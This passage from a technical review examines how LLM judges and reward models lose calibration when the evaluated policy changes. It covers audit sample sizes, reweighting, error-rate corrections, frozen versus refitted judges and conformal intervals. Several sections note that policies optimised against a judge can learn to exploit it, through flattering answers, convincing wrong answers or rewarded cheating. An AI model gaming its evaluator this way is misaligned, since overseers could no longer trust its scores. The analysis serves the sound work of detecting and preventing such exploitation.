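Landesberg and Narayan repeated the test on MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose unit tests provide objective labels. GPT-4o wrote the base policy's programs, and GPT-4o mini judged how likely each program was to pass. The last column is the actual pass rate minus the mean residual, as the identity implies.

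| Policy | Actual pass rate | Mean residual | Estimate from the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (base) | 87.4% | – | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | Passed the test | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | Passed the test | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −28.0 points | 84.0% |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o mini's failure to the model judging its own work. That may be part of the cause, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the judge's scores carried little information about correctness. The calibrated judge gave GPT-4o mini exactly the base policy's pass rate, and gave the deliberately buggy policy almost the same rate. Landesberg and Narayan also report that the judge could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. When a judge's scores carry no information, the best calibration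 map gives every program the base policy's average, so the mean residual is just the difference in quality between the two policies. An outside judge this weak would have failed on GPT-4o mini's programs too.

The two policies that passed the test were easy cases because their pass rates were within 0.2 points of the base policy's. They would have passed even if the judge had given every program the same score. A pass is more convincing when the new policy is clearly better or worse than the base policy. The same caution applies to the Arena benchmark, where the policies that passed seem to have had similar values, around 0.75.

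### Why reweighting the old answers failed

A developer could reweight the base policy's answers by their density ratios instead of having the new policy answer the prompts. When Landesberg and Narayan tried this with stabilised weights, the method ordered pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had expected stabilising the weights to make it work.

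| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage | Precision-floor factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

#### What the stabilised weights hid

Stabilising replaces the raw weights with smoother ones that depend only on the judge's score and have a mean of 1. The new weights are a low-variance mixture of weights that rise with the score, weights that fall with it, and equal weights. This raises the effective sample size, but largely by discarding the information that distinguishes the policies.

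Reweighting in effect gave every policy roughly the base policy's score, and a short calculation shows why. When the weights W average one, the reweighted value is the base policy's average plus the covariance between W and the calibrated scores. The magnitude of that covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For the unhelpful policy, an effective sample size of 84.6% means that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.43, and scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The estimate therefore cannot be more than about 0.21 below the base policy's value, but the true gap is at least 0.27 and probably nearer 0.6. For the parallel-universe policy, the limit is 0.11.

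#### Target-typicality coverage and the precision floor

Target-typicality coverage measures how often the base policy writes answers that would be ordinary for the new one. Each answer's score is how improbable it is, per token, under the new policy. The threshold is the score that 90% of the new policy's own answers fall below, and coverage is the share of the base policy's answers that also fall below it. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reweighting if coverage is under 70%. Only the clone met that threshold.

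The precision floor expresses the cost of poor coverage as a standard error. Let T be the set of answers below the threshold, α the share of the new policy's answers in T (0.9 by construction) and β the share of the base policy's. The variance of a weighted label is at least the part that comes from noise in the labels themselves. If this noise has a standard deviation of at least σ for every answer in T, that part is at least σ² times the average of W² over T. The average works out as

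(α²/β) · (1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies within T. With n logged answers, the standard error is therefore at least

(σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²).

The last column of the table shows how far the floor lies above σ/√n. If repeated labels of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.1, the floor with 4,961 answers is 0.034 for the premium policy and 0.086 for the parallel-universe policy. Both floors are too high to detect a difference of 0.02, the target that the paper's thresholds assume.

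The coverage penalty α/√β is only 1.3 for the parallel-universe policy and 2.1 for the premium one, so most of the factors of 60.5 and 23.8 must come from the mismatch within T, although the paper attributes the failure mainly to coverage. The parallel-universe policy has the best coverage of the three altered policies but the worst floor, so passing a coverage threshold would not guarantee a precise estimate.

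#### The clone

Errors in the log-probabilities made things worse. They cut the clone's effective sample size from 100% to 26% and seem to have lowered its target-typicality coverage to 79.6%, when it should have been 90%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the errors come from differences in tokenisation, randomness in the company's servers and rounding, and say they cannot separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage.

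Their simulation shows that perfect log-probabilities would not have been enough for long answers. With exact weights and a medium or large shift between policies, target-typicality coverage fell from over 80% for 25-token answers to under 1% for 400-token answers, and the error of the reweighted estimate grew to about 0.5. Scoring fresh answers from the new policy kept the error near 0.01 at every length.

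Combining fresh answers with reweighted old ones did not help either. Ranking accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for fresh answers alone. The software's developers now keep reweighting only in an old, frozen version. Generating new answers with a language model takes little compute, so there is usually little reason to reuse old ones for this purpose.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a mean residual of 0.05, and individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a residual of that size, the number of labels is

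n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.3² / 0.05² ≈ 280.

| Labels from the new policy | Smallest residual with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a residual of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 65% |
| 280 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 1,770 | 0.02 | over 99% |

The suggested 50 to 200 labels are therefore enough to detect a gross failure but not a modest one. About ten would have exposed the unhelpful policy. Testing four policies at a significance threshold of 0.0125 each raises the requirement from 280 to about 400 labels per policy.

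This calculation treats the map f as fixed, which is right for testing whether this particular map is biased for the new policy. Attributing the bias to the change of policy is harder, because the map has an error of its own. If the developer fitted it on 250 labels with the same spread, a test that allows for that error has only about a 48% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 with 280 new labels.

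Auditing can easily require more labels than calibration. The Arena benchmark's headline result, a total cost 14 times lower than labelling everything, includes about 250 calibration labels but no audits. At the paper's prices, auditing four policies with 280 labels each would raise the cost from $4.05 to about $6.50, which is about 8 times lower than labelling everything. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that auditing adds 10% to 20% to the cost, but that would pay for only about 45 to 90 labels per policy.

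### What a passed test leaves open

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small. In an example from their software, Landesberg and Narayan show an audit that passes with 48 labels. The mean residual is +0.007, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06, but the audit had about a 43% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05. The later documentation for *CJE* adds "inconclusive" as a possible outcome.

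A stricter rule keeps the calibration only if the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and the same spread of residuals, a policy with no bias would need about 380 labels for an 80% chance of passing. A small sample makes a pass less likely under this rule, whereas it makes a pass more likely under the original test.

Collecting more labels does not reveal errors that cancel in the mean residual. Suppose half of a policy's answers are flattering and overrated by 0.2, while the other half are curt and underrated by 0.2. The mean residual is zero and the estimate of the policy's average quality is correct, but the calibration is not safe to train on. If both kinds of answer are equally good, the exponential tilt at β = 5 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(5 × 0.4), or 7.4. Flattering answers then make up 88% of the output, and the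 mean residual becomes −0.15. A test result therefore applies only to the policy that supplied the labels, and may no longer hold after further optimisation.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking for this by sorting the answers into ten bands by score and examining the mean residual in each band. This works if the flattering answers mostly score high and the curt ones mostly score low. If both kinds get the same scores, their errors still cancel within each band, and the developer has to group the answers by length or some other feature instead.

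Bands also need many more labels. Dividing 280 labels among ten bands leaves 28 in each. With a threshold adjusted for ten tests, only residuals of about 0.21 or more would have at least an 80% chance of being detected. Lowering that to 0.05 in every band would take about 4,800 labels. With few labels, it is probably better to use four or five bands chosen to match a suspected flaw.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect from an average. If 1% of a policy's answers are overrated by 0.8, they contribute only −0.008 to the mean residual, and detecting that would take about 11,000 labels. But a random sample of 280 has a 94% chance of containing at least one of these answers, so reading the answers with the largest residuals is likely to reveal the problem long before the test does. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the chance that the sample contains one drops to about 3%,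 so finding one reliably requires deliberately labeling suspicious answers.

### Correcting a judge by its error rates

When labels are simply right or wrong, there is a different way to correct a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If a share θ of a policy's answers are correct, the judge accepts a share

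p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Calibration from scores to labels assumes that answers with a given score are correct equally often under both policies. Lee and colleagues instead assume that the judge's rate of accepting correct answers is the same under both policies, and so is its rate of accepting incorrect ones.

For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and reject 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7). If it is calibrated on a policy that is right half the time, 75% of the answers it accepts are correct, and 12.5% of the answers it rejects are correct. One new policy is right more often, and the judge's error rates stay the same. A second new policy is right no more often than the original, but it has learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, so the judge rejects only half of them.

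| Policy | Actually correct | Accepted by the judge | Estimate from score-to-label calibration | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration policy | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| More accurate policy | 80% | 78% | 61% | 80% |
| More convincing policy | 50% | 70% | 56% | 67% |

For the more accurate policy, the error-rate correction is exact, while score-to-label calibration is 19 points too low. Lee and colleagues address this kind of shift, and in their simulations, only their estimator remained unbiased out of the five tested. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the result on 9,999 preference comparisons. The test data had 51% positive labels, and changing the calibration set's share to 30% or 70% biased their own method by 0.14 in either direction, while the error-rate correction's bias stayed below 0.007 on average.

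For the more convincing policy, the error-rate correction is off by 17 points and score-to-label calibration by 6. The correction's error equals the increase in wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers (here 10 points), divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1 (here 0.6). This denominator is smaller for a weaker judge, so the error is larger. Optimising a policy against a judge tends to produce this second kind of change, because it rewards wrong answers that the judge accepts.

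Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling error. When the calibration and test data had the same share of positive labels, Landesberg and Narayan's intervals were about one-ninth as wide as those from the error-rate correction (±0.015 versus ±0.136). Part of this gap arises because the error-rate correction first converts the judge's continuous score to a yes or no.

It may be better to skip the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that, for a policy that is right half the time and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the corrected estimate is more precise than the average of the same number of human labels only if both rates exceed about 85%. They note in a later conference poster that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena were accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

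If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, one recommended method is to estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group, and average the results. This works if the policy has only started writing longer answers. If it has found a new way to make wrong answers convincing, the error rates within every group can change, and measuring the new rates requires labels on the new policy's answers.

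## Fixed and updated evaluators on tasks with checkable answers

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so researchers can measure an evaluator's error on every answer a policy gives, instead of only the 50 or 200 an expert has time to label. Two experiments have used such checks to test whether an evaluator can stay fixed while the answers change, and their results seem to conflict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers needed refitting for newer ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the gap between a frozen judge's scores and the truth hardly changed during a training run.

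### Old judges and new answers

Singh and colleagues sorted nine open models by how often they solved problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Four weak, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of them, and five strong ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers sampled 20 answers per problem from each model and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

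They then fine-tuned three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on 70,000 samples of either weak or strong answers to the same questions, using example verdicts and explanations generated by GPT-4o. They used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate explanations that reach the right verdict, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer those explanations to ones that reach the wrong verdict, and the third method combines the two losses. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first answer scores zero.

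Write A(weak, strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers and tested on strong ones, and so on. The paper defines four measures:

- FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak), the change when an old judge meets new answers.
- RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong), the gain on new answers from refitting.
- BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak), the change on old answers from refitting.
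- CompatibilityShift = A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong), the change when a new judge meets old answers.

The accuracies in the paper give these values, in percentage points, for questions that the judges had not trained on:

| Judge and recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
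| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Average | −3.6 | +4.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

(The paper's text puts the RefreshAdvantage of Mistral-24B with DPO at 7.6 points, but the accuracies give 4.4.)

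Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. The judges may have been out of date, but strong models' mistakes may also simply be harder to spot. The same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points before any fine-tuning, when they had not yet been fitted to old answers. Without fine-tuning they scored only 28% to 41%, which makes them an imperfect control, but their losses were as large as the average FutureProof value.

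RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers, and it was positive in all nine cases. Part of the gain may come from strong answers being better training material in general. If only matching the test answers mattered, refitting would lose as many points on old answers as it gains on new ones, but it lost only 1.1 on average. If the two effects are additive, matching accounts for about 2.6 points, and training on strong answers adds another 1.5 on either test set. This also explains the asymmetry that Singh and colleagues stress: replacing the old judge with a refitted one loses little on old answers, but keeping the old judge loses more on new answers.

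The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, where the paper tests two of the judges. FutureProof averaged −0.9 points, and RefreshAdvantage averaged +2.7.

#### Continuing to train the old judge

A developer could also keep the old judge and train it a little further. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak answers and gave them one pass over the strong ones. They conclude that for two of the three judges, this nearly removed the benefit of training a new judge from scratch. Their accuracies on strong answers to unseen questions suggest otherwise:

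| Judge | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Each updated judge remained about four points behind the new one. Ministral's FutureProof value improved from −1.6 to −0.4, but only because the judge got worse on weak answers, so FutureProof can be a misleading target. The new judges were trained for three passes over the strong answers and the updated ones for one, so longer training might narrow the gap. The experiment did not test a judge trained on both sets together, although pooling old and new labels worked best for the reward models of Wolf and colleagues.

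#### New questions

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new answers did. On average, the judges were 4.9 points less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on than on new answers to questions they had. Accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10 points for Mistral-24B. The untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of questions, so the new questions were not noticeably harder. The drop likely occurs because a judge partly memorizes the solutions to its training problems.

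In the translation experiment from the first section, by contrast, changing the prompts did less harm than changing the answers. The difference matters for reinforcement learning because training often reuses a limited set of prompts, and a judge refitted on those prompts may look several points better during training than on users' questions.

### A frozen judge during training

The judge in Calibrated Decision Rewards is FxAI-DM, a product of FuturixAI, the company that ran the experiment. It is a Qwen3.8-27B model with a trained output layer that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. For each maths solution, it estimates the probability p that the final answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. The researchers present the options in both orders, average the results and convert them to a score:

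r = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled solutions by four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and then kept both values fixed. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turn a raw probability of 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.5 into 0.36.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained for 100 steps on this score. A second run used a softmax judge, the original Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt and calibration labels. Its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters as the next token.

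Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, was 0.074 for FxAI-DM and 0.141 for the softmax judge (see the second section). It is the average of the absolute gaps within ten score bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. FxAI-DM's average score was about 0.05 too low throughout the run, and the softmax judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

Much of both errors could therefore come from scores that are uniformly too low. Such an offset does no harm in these runs because they used GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the average score of each group of eight answers to a prompt. Training depends on how the judge ranks and spaces answers within a group. When only one of the eight was correct, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%.

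| Reward used for training | Accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The policies trained with the two judges differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy. The run with the answer key is a useful control for exploitation. Training on the answer key lengthened the policy's answers from 837 to 1,049 tokens, about as much as training on FxAI-DM's score did (1,056 tokens), so the added length is not by itself evidence of exploitation.

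#### Where the calibration failed

The researchers also trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the base policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. FxAI-DM's average probability was now 0.28, while 17% of the answers were correct. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

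A change in the share of correct answers would explain both errors, the low scores in the first run and the high ones in the second. In the calibration set, 36% of the answers were correct. Suppose the judge's scores for right answers keep the same distribution, and so do its scores for wrong ones, but the share of right answers falls to 17%. The odds that an answer with any given score is correct are then multiplied by

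(0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64) = 0.36,

so an answer with a score of 0.5 would be correct only 27% of the time. If the share rises above 36%, as it almost certainly did in the first run, the scores become too low. This is the kind of shift for which the error-rate correction in the previous section works well.

The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the share of correct answers is only part of the explanation. The chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one fell from 0.956 in the first run to 0.89, and it gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5. The paper proposes recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems but does not test this. On programming problems, a hundred labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Refitting a and b would not change how the judge ranks answers.

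The policy showed no sign of having learned to exploit the judge. On the hard problems, the share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. But the policies that learned to manipulate gpt-oss-120b, described earlier, needed 700 to 1,000 steps, so 100 steps can't rule out a later failure. The result also comes from one small policy, one random seed per reward and one subject, and from a company testing its own judge.

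### Why the two results may differ

The choice of problems probably explains a good part of the difference. Singh and colleagues kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and they compared pairs of answers to the same problem. FuturixAI's first run used the whole range of problems, and in 57% of its groups the policy got all eight answers right or all eight wrong. With that mix, a judge can be well calibrated largely by recognising which problems are easy for the policy, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same problem. The frozen judge's calibration also got worse when only hard problems remained.

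The two experiments also measure different things. Uniformly inflated scores don't affect pairwise accuracy, and calibration error can stay low while the judge gets worse at comparing answers to the same problem. The 59.3% figure comes closest to Singh and colleagues' measure, but it pools the whole run, so it would not show a decline over time.

The shift during FuturixAI's run was also much smaller. Training raised the policy's accuracy by under five points, whereas the strong models in the other experiment solved about twice as many problems as the weak ones. None of FxAI-DM's calibration answers came from Qwen3-1.7B, so there was already a change of model before training began. But the flat gap over 100 steps is evidence only about the small further shift during training.

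Judge strength is a less convincing explanation. Scoring is easier for a 27-billion-parameter judge with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy than for an 8-billion-parameter judge with a 70-billion-parameter model, but the largest judge in Singh and colleagues' experiment had the worst single FutureProof value, −6.2.

Another possible explanation is that the frozen judge learned little from its calibration answers. FuturixAI fitted only two numbers to them, too few to store what a weak model's mistakes look like, while Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their judges for 2,800 steps. If so, a strong general-purpose judge with a small recalibration layer would need refitting less often than a specialised one, but neither experiment varied the number of fitted parameters.

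None of the answers in Singh and colleagues' test came from a policy trained against the judge, so the losses they measured may understate the effect of optimisation. A more direct test compares frozen and refitted versions of the same evaluator within a training run.

### Refitting at every step

An answer checker labels every output of the current policy for free, so a developer can refit the evaluator whenever the policy changes. Refitting this often is far more expensive with human labels. R2M also updates its reward model at every step, but it has to generate its own labels.

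Moonshot AI used an answer checker to update the critic of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the critic compares pairs of the policy's answers against written rubrics, and the resulting ranking becomes the reward. The policy also answers maths, coding and other problems that a program can check. Moonshot continually trains the critic on these answers and their verified results, expecting its improved judgement to carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

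The developers describe this loop without giving a loss function and report no comparison with a frozen critic. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adds that they did not report whether the critic's scores were calibrated. The labels cover the policy's current answers, but only on prompts with checkable answers. If the policy learns to flatter people who ask for advice, correct labels on its algebra answers are unlikely to reveal it.

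#### A balanced update

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, do give an update rule and compare it with freezing. Their evaluator estimates after every token whether the solution will end in a correct answer. It is itself a language model, and its score after t tokens is

v(t) = (β/t) · Σ log [π_φ(yᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the first t tokens. π_φ(yᵢ) is the probability that the evaluator gives token i after everything before it, π_ref(yᵢ) is the corresponding probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. If the final answer is right, the loss at each token is −log σ(v − m), and if it is wrong, the loss is −log(1 − σ(v + m)). The margin m pushes the two groups of scores apart.

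This evaluator would go out of date even if the policy kept producing the same partial solutions. A better policy is more likely to complete a given partial proof correctly, so the correct score for the same text rises during training. This is concept shift, as described in the first section, so the evaluator has to learn from solutions that the current policy completed.

Simply continuing with the same loss on the latest answers can go wrong, because an easy prompt may produce almost nothing but correct answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues therefore use μ, the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are correct, in two ways:

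1. They add logit(μ) to the score inside the loss, so the evaluator only has to learn how an answer differs from what is usual for that prompt.
2. They multiply the loss by 1 − μ for a correct answer and by μ for a wrong one.

Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, all scores start at zero and the margin is zero. With neither change, the correct answers together push the scores up seven times as hard as the wrong one pushes them down. Either change alone makes the upward and downward pushes equal. With both, the wrong answer pushes seven times as hard as the correct answers combined, so the rarer outcome dominates the update. When all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the second change gives them zero weight.

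The researchers compared five versions using Llama 3.2 1B. Under plain updates, the evaluator's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen evaluator. Either change alone prevented the collapse, and using both worked best. With Qwen3-0.6B, the average score on five maths benchmarks was 15.4 with plain updates and 16.7 with both changes. The frozen evaluator appears only in training curves for the Llama model, so the benefit of updating it is hard to judge on held-out problems. In all these runs, the policy also received the checker's result for each final answer, which limits the damage a bad evaluator can do.

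#### One model as policy and judge

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself as the evaluator. After each batch, it turns the policy's checked answers into three kinds of training exercise for the same model: deciding whether an answer is right, choosing the better of two, and correcting a wrong one. The data used to train the model as a judge therefore always come from the current policy.

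They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text:

| Training | Average on seven maths benchmarks | Average on reward benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Full method | 58.8 | 54.1 |

The paper describes a feedback loop in which a more accurate reward leads to a better policy. But the checker supplies the reward for answering, so the model's own verdicts are never used as the reward in that part of training. The results are better evidence that learning to judge and learning to solve help each other than that an updated judge gives a better reward than a fixed one.

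#### When the label is wrong too

Frequent refitting helps only if the labels come from a reliable source. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies simulated environments in which the observed reward includes a bonus for cheating. A reward model that kept training on this signal would learn to reward cheating, so one of the paper's baselines freezes the reward model after pretraining. This worked where the model had already learned the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment it had not, and the agent learned to exploit the reward model.

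A maths answer key has few such flaws, though it can still reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. A language model that labels essays is much more likely to have them.

### Critics for tasks without an answer key

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, extended the idea of updating an evaluator alongside the policy to creative writing and research reports. Their critic gives written advice instead of a score. The policy and the critic both start as Qwen3-8B, and each of three rounds has two parts:

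1. **Update the critic.** The policy writes a draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the policy revises the draft once for each. A fixed gpt-oss-120B judge rates each revision process from 1 to 10, considering whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect improved. If the four ratings are r₁ to r₄, training raises or lowers the probability of critique i in proportion to (rᵢ − average) / standard deviation.
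2. **Update the policy.** The policy revises new drafts using the updated critic's advice. A judge that cannot see the critiques compares each revision with its draft, and the policy trains by DPO on 2,000 pairs in which the revision was better.

All four critiques in a group are of the same draft from the same policy, so differences in their ratings can't come from an easier prompt or a more capable policy.

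The main comparison is with a critic trained once against the original policy, using the same total of 6,000 prompts for the critic and 6,000 pairs for the policy:

| Policy | WritingBench | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Trained with critic updated once | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| Trained with critic updated in three rounds | 76.72 | 76.14% |

The extra rounds added 0.76 points on WritingBench, about a fifth of the 3.63 points gained with the static critic. This gain is small but probably real, since a majority of human annotators preferred the three-round policy on 36 of 50 writing prompts and the policy trained with the static critic on five, with eight ties.

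The cause of the gain is less certain, because the policy's training schedule changed too. The three-round policy trained on revisions of its own recent drafts, while the other learned from drafts by the original policy. Running three rounds with a frozen critic would show how much of the gain came from updating the critic.

In a separate experiment that better isolates the critic's effect, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting point, changing only the policy that used their advice during training. Each critic then supplied advice for training Qwen3-8B. The critic tailored to Llama-3.2-3B improved Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 2.29 points, the one tailored to Qwen3-4B by 2.75, and the one tailored to Qwen3-8B by 3.63. A critic tailored to a weaker policy therefore kept most of its value, much as the judges trained on weak models' answers did.

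The gpt-oss-120B judge never changes, so this method shifts the problem of an outdated evaluator to the judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rate 800 of the revision processes with the same rubric, and it chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the ratings reflect a quirk of one judge, but two language models can share a weakness.

Periodic human labels would tie the evaluator more closely to human judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that writes critiques and a second model that scores them. At every iteration, the second model first trains on the policy's latest critiques for a subset of examples that have human feedback, then scores the critiques for the remaining examples. If it scored first, it would still be fitted to the previous version of the policy.

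### Comparing scores from different dates

Once the evaluator changes, a higher score no longer means a better policy. Let f₁ be the old evaluator and f₂ the new one. The reported improvement from an old policy to a new one is

f₂(new answers) − f₁(old answers) = [f₂(new answers) − f₂(old answers)] + [f₂(old answers) − f₁(old answers)],

with each term averaged over the answers. The first bracket compares the policies on one scale. The second is the change of scale, and it can easily be the larger of the two. The judges in Calibrated Decision Rewards used the same calibration labels, but one scored about 0.05 below the truth and the other about 0.11. Switching from the softmax judge to FxAI-DM halfway through a run would have raised the average score by about 0.06 without any change in the policy, which is more than the 0.046 by which training improved its accuracy on MATH500.

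A developer needs the old answers to separate the two terms, so they should store a sample of answers from every policy version and rescore it after each refit. Rescoring needs no new labels. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across answers, the average change over 1,000 stored answers has a standard error of about 0.003. The developer also needs to be able to reproduce the old evaluator. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends storing rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation rules under the same version number as the reward model, because changing any of them changes the reward.

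Rescoring puts both policies on one scale but can't show whether the new scale is better than the old one. Testing that requires labels on the stored answers, and the evaluator must never train on those questions. Otherwise a refitted judge could appear to improve by about five points, the average difference between seen and unseen questions in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

*Reward Engine* (2026), a system for building rewards for tool-using AI agents, treats the labelled set like a software regression test. It accepts a repair to the evaluator only if the repaired version passes on the cases collected so far. It then freezes the evaluator while it is in use, so all scores from one period are comparable.

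However, a test set containing only old answers would be too conservative. In Singh and colleagues' maths experiment, training on strong answers made the judge more accurate on strong answers in all nine cases, but less accurate on weak ones in six. A rule that allowed no loss on old answers would have rejected those six refits. The labelled set therefore needs a new sample from each policy version, such as the labels collected to measure its mean residual, and should keep the older samples unchanged. Reporting accuracy separately for each sample would show whether a refit had improved the evaluator on current answers and how much accuracy the evaluator had lost on earlier ones.

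## Limiting and monitoring the shift with conformal methods

An average over many answers can hide large errors on individual ones. Conformal prediction, pioneered by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, gives each score its own interval, which should contain the label a chosen share of the time. When a policy changes, the intervals widen if the calibration set has little data on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Researchers have since adapted the method to limit how far a policy shifts and to monitor a model after deployment.

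### Intervals from ranked errors

For example, a conformal method might take a fitted evaluator and 99 labelled answers not used to fit it, and rank the evaluator's errors on those answers by size. If a new answer comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors. If that error is 0.10, the 90% interval for the new answer is the evaluator's score plus or minus 0.10.

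The argument works for any evaluator because it needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new answers is equally likely. But a poor evaluator gets wide intervals. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) built sets of plausible grades for Llama-3.1-70B judging the coherence of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. With a 90% coverage target, the average set contained three of the five grades, even though the calibration and test examples came from random splits of the same data.

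A change of policy breaks exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each known error by its answer's density ratio. The new answer gets a weight too, and the method treats its error as infinite because it is not yet known. The method then scales the weights to total 100% and adds them up from the smallest error to the largest. The error at which the total reaches 90% is the half-width of the interval.

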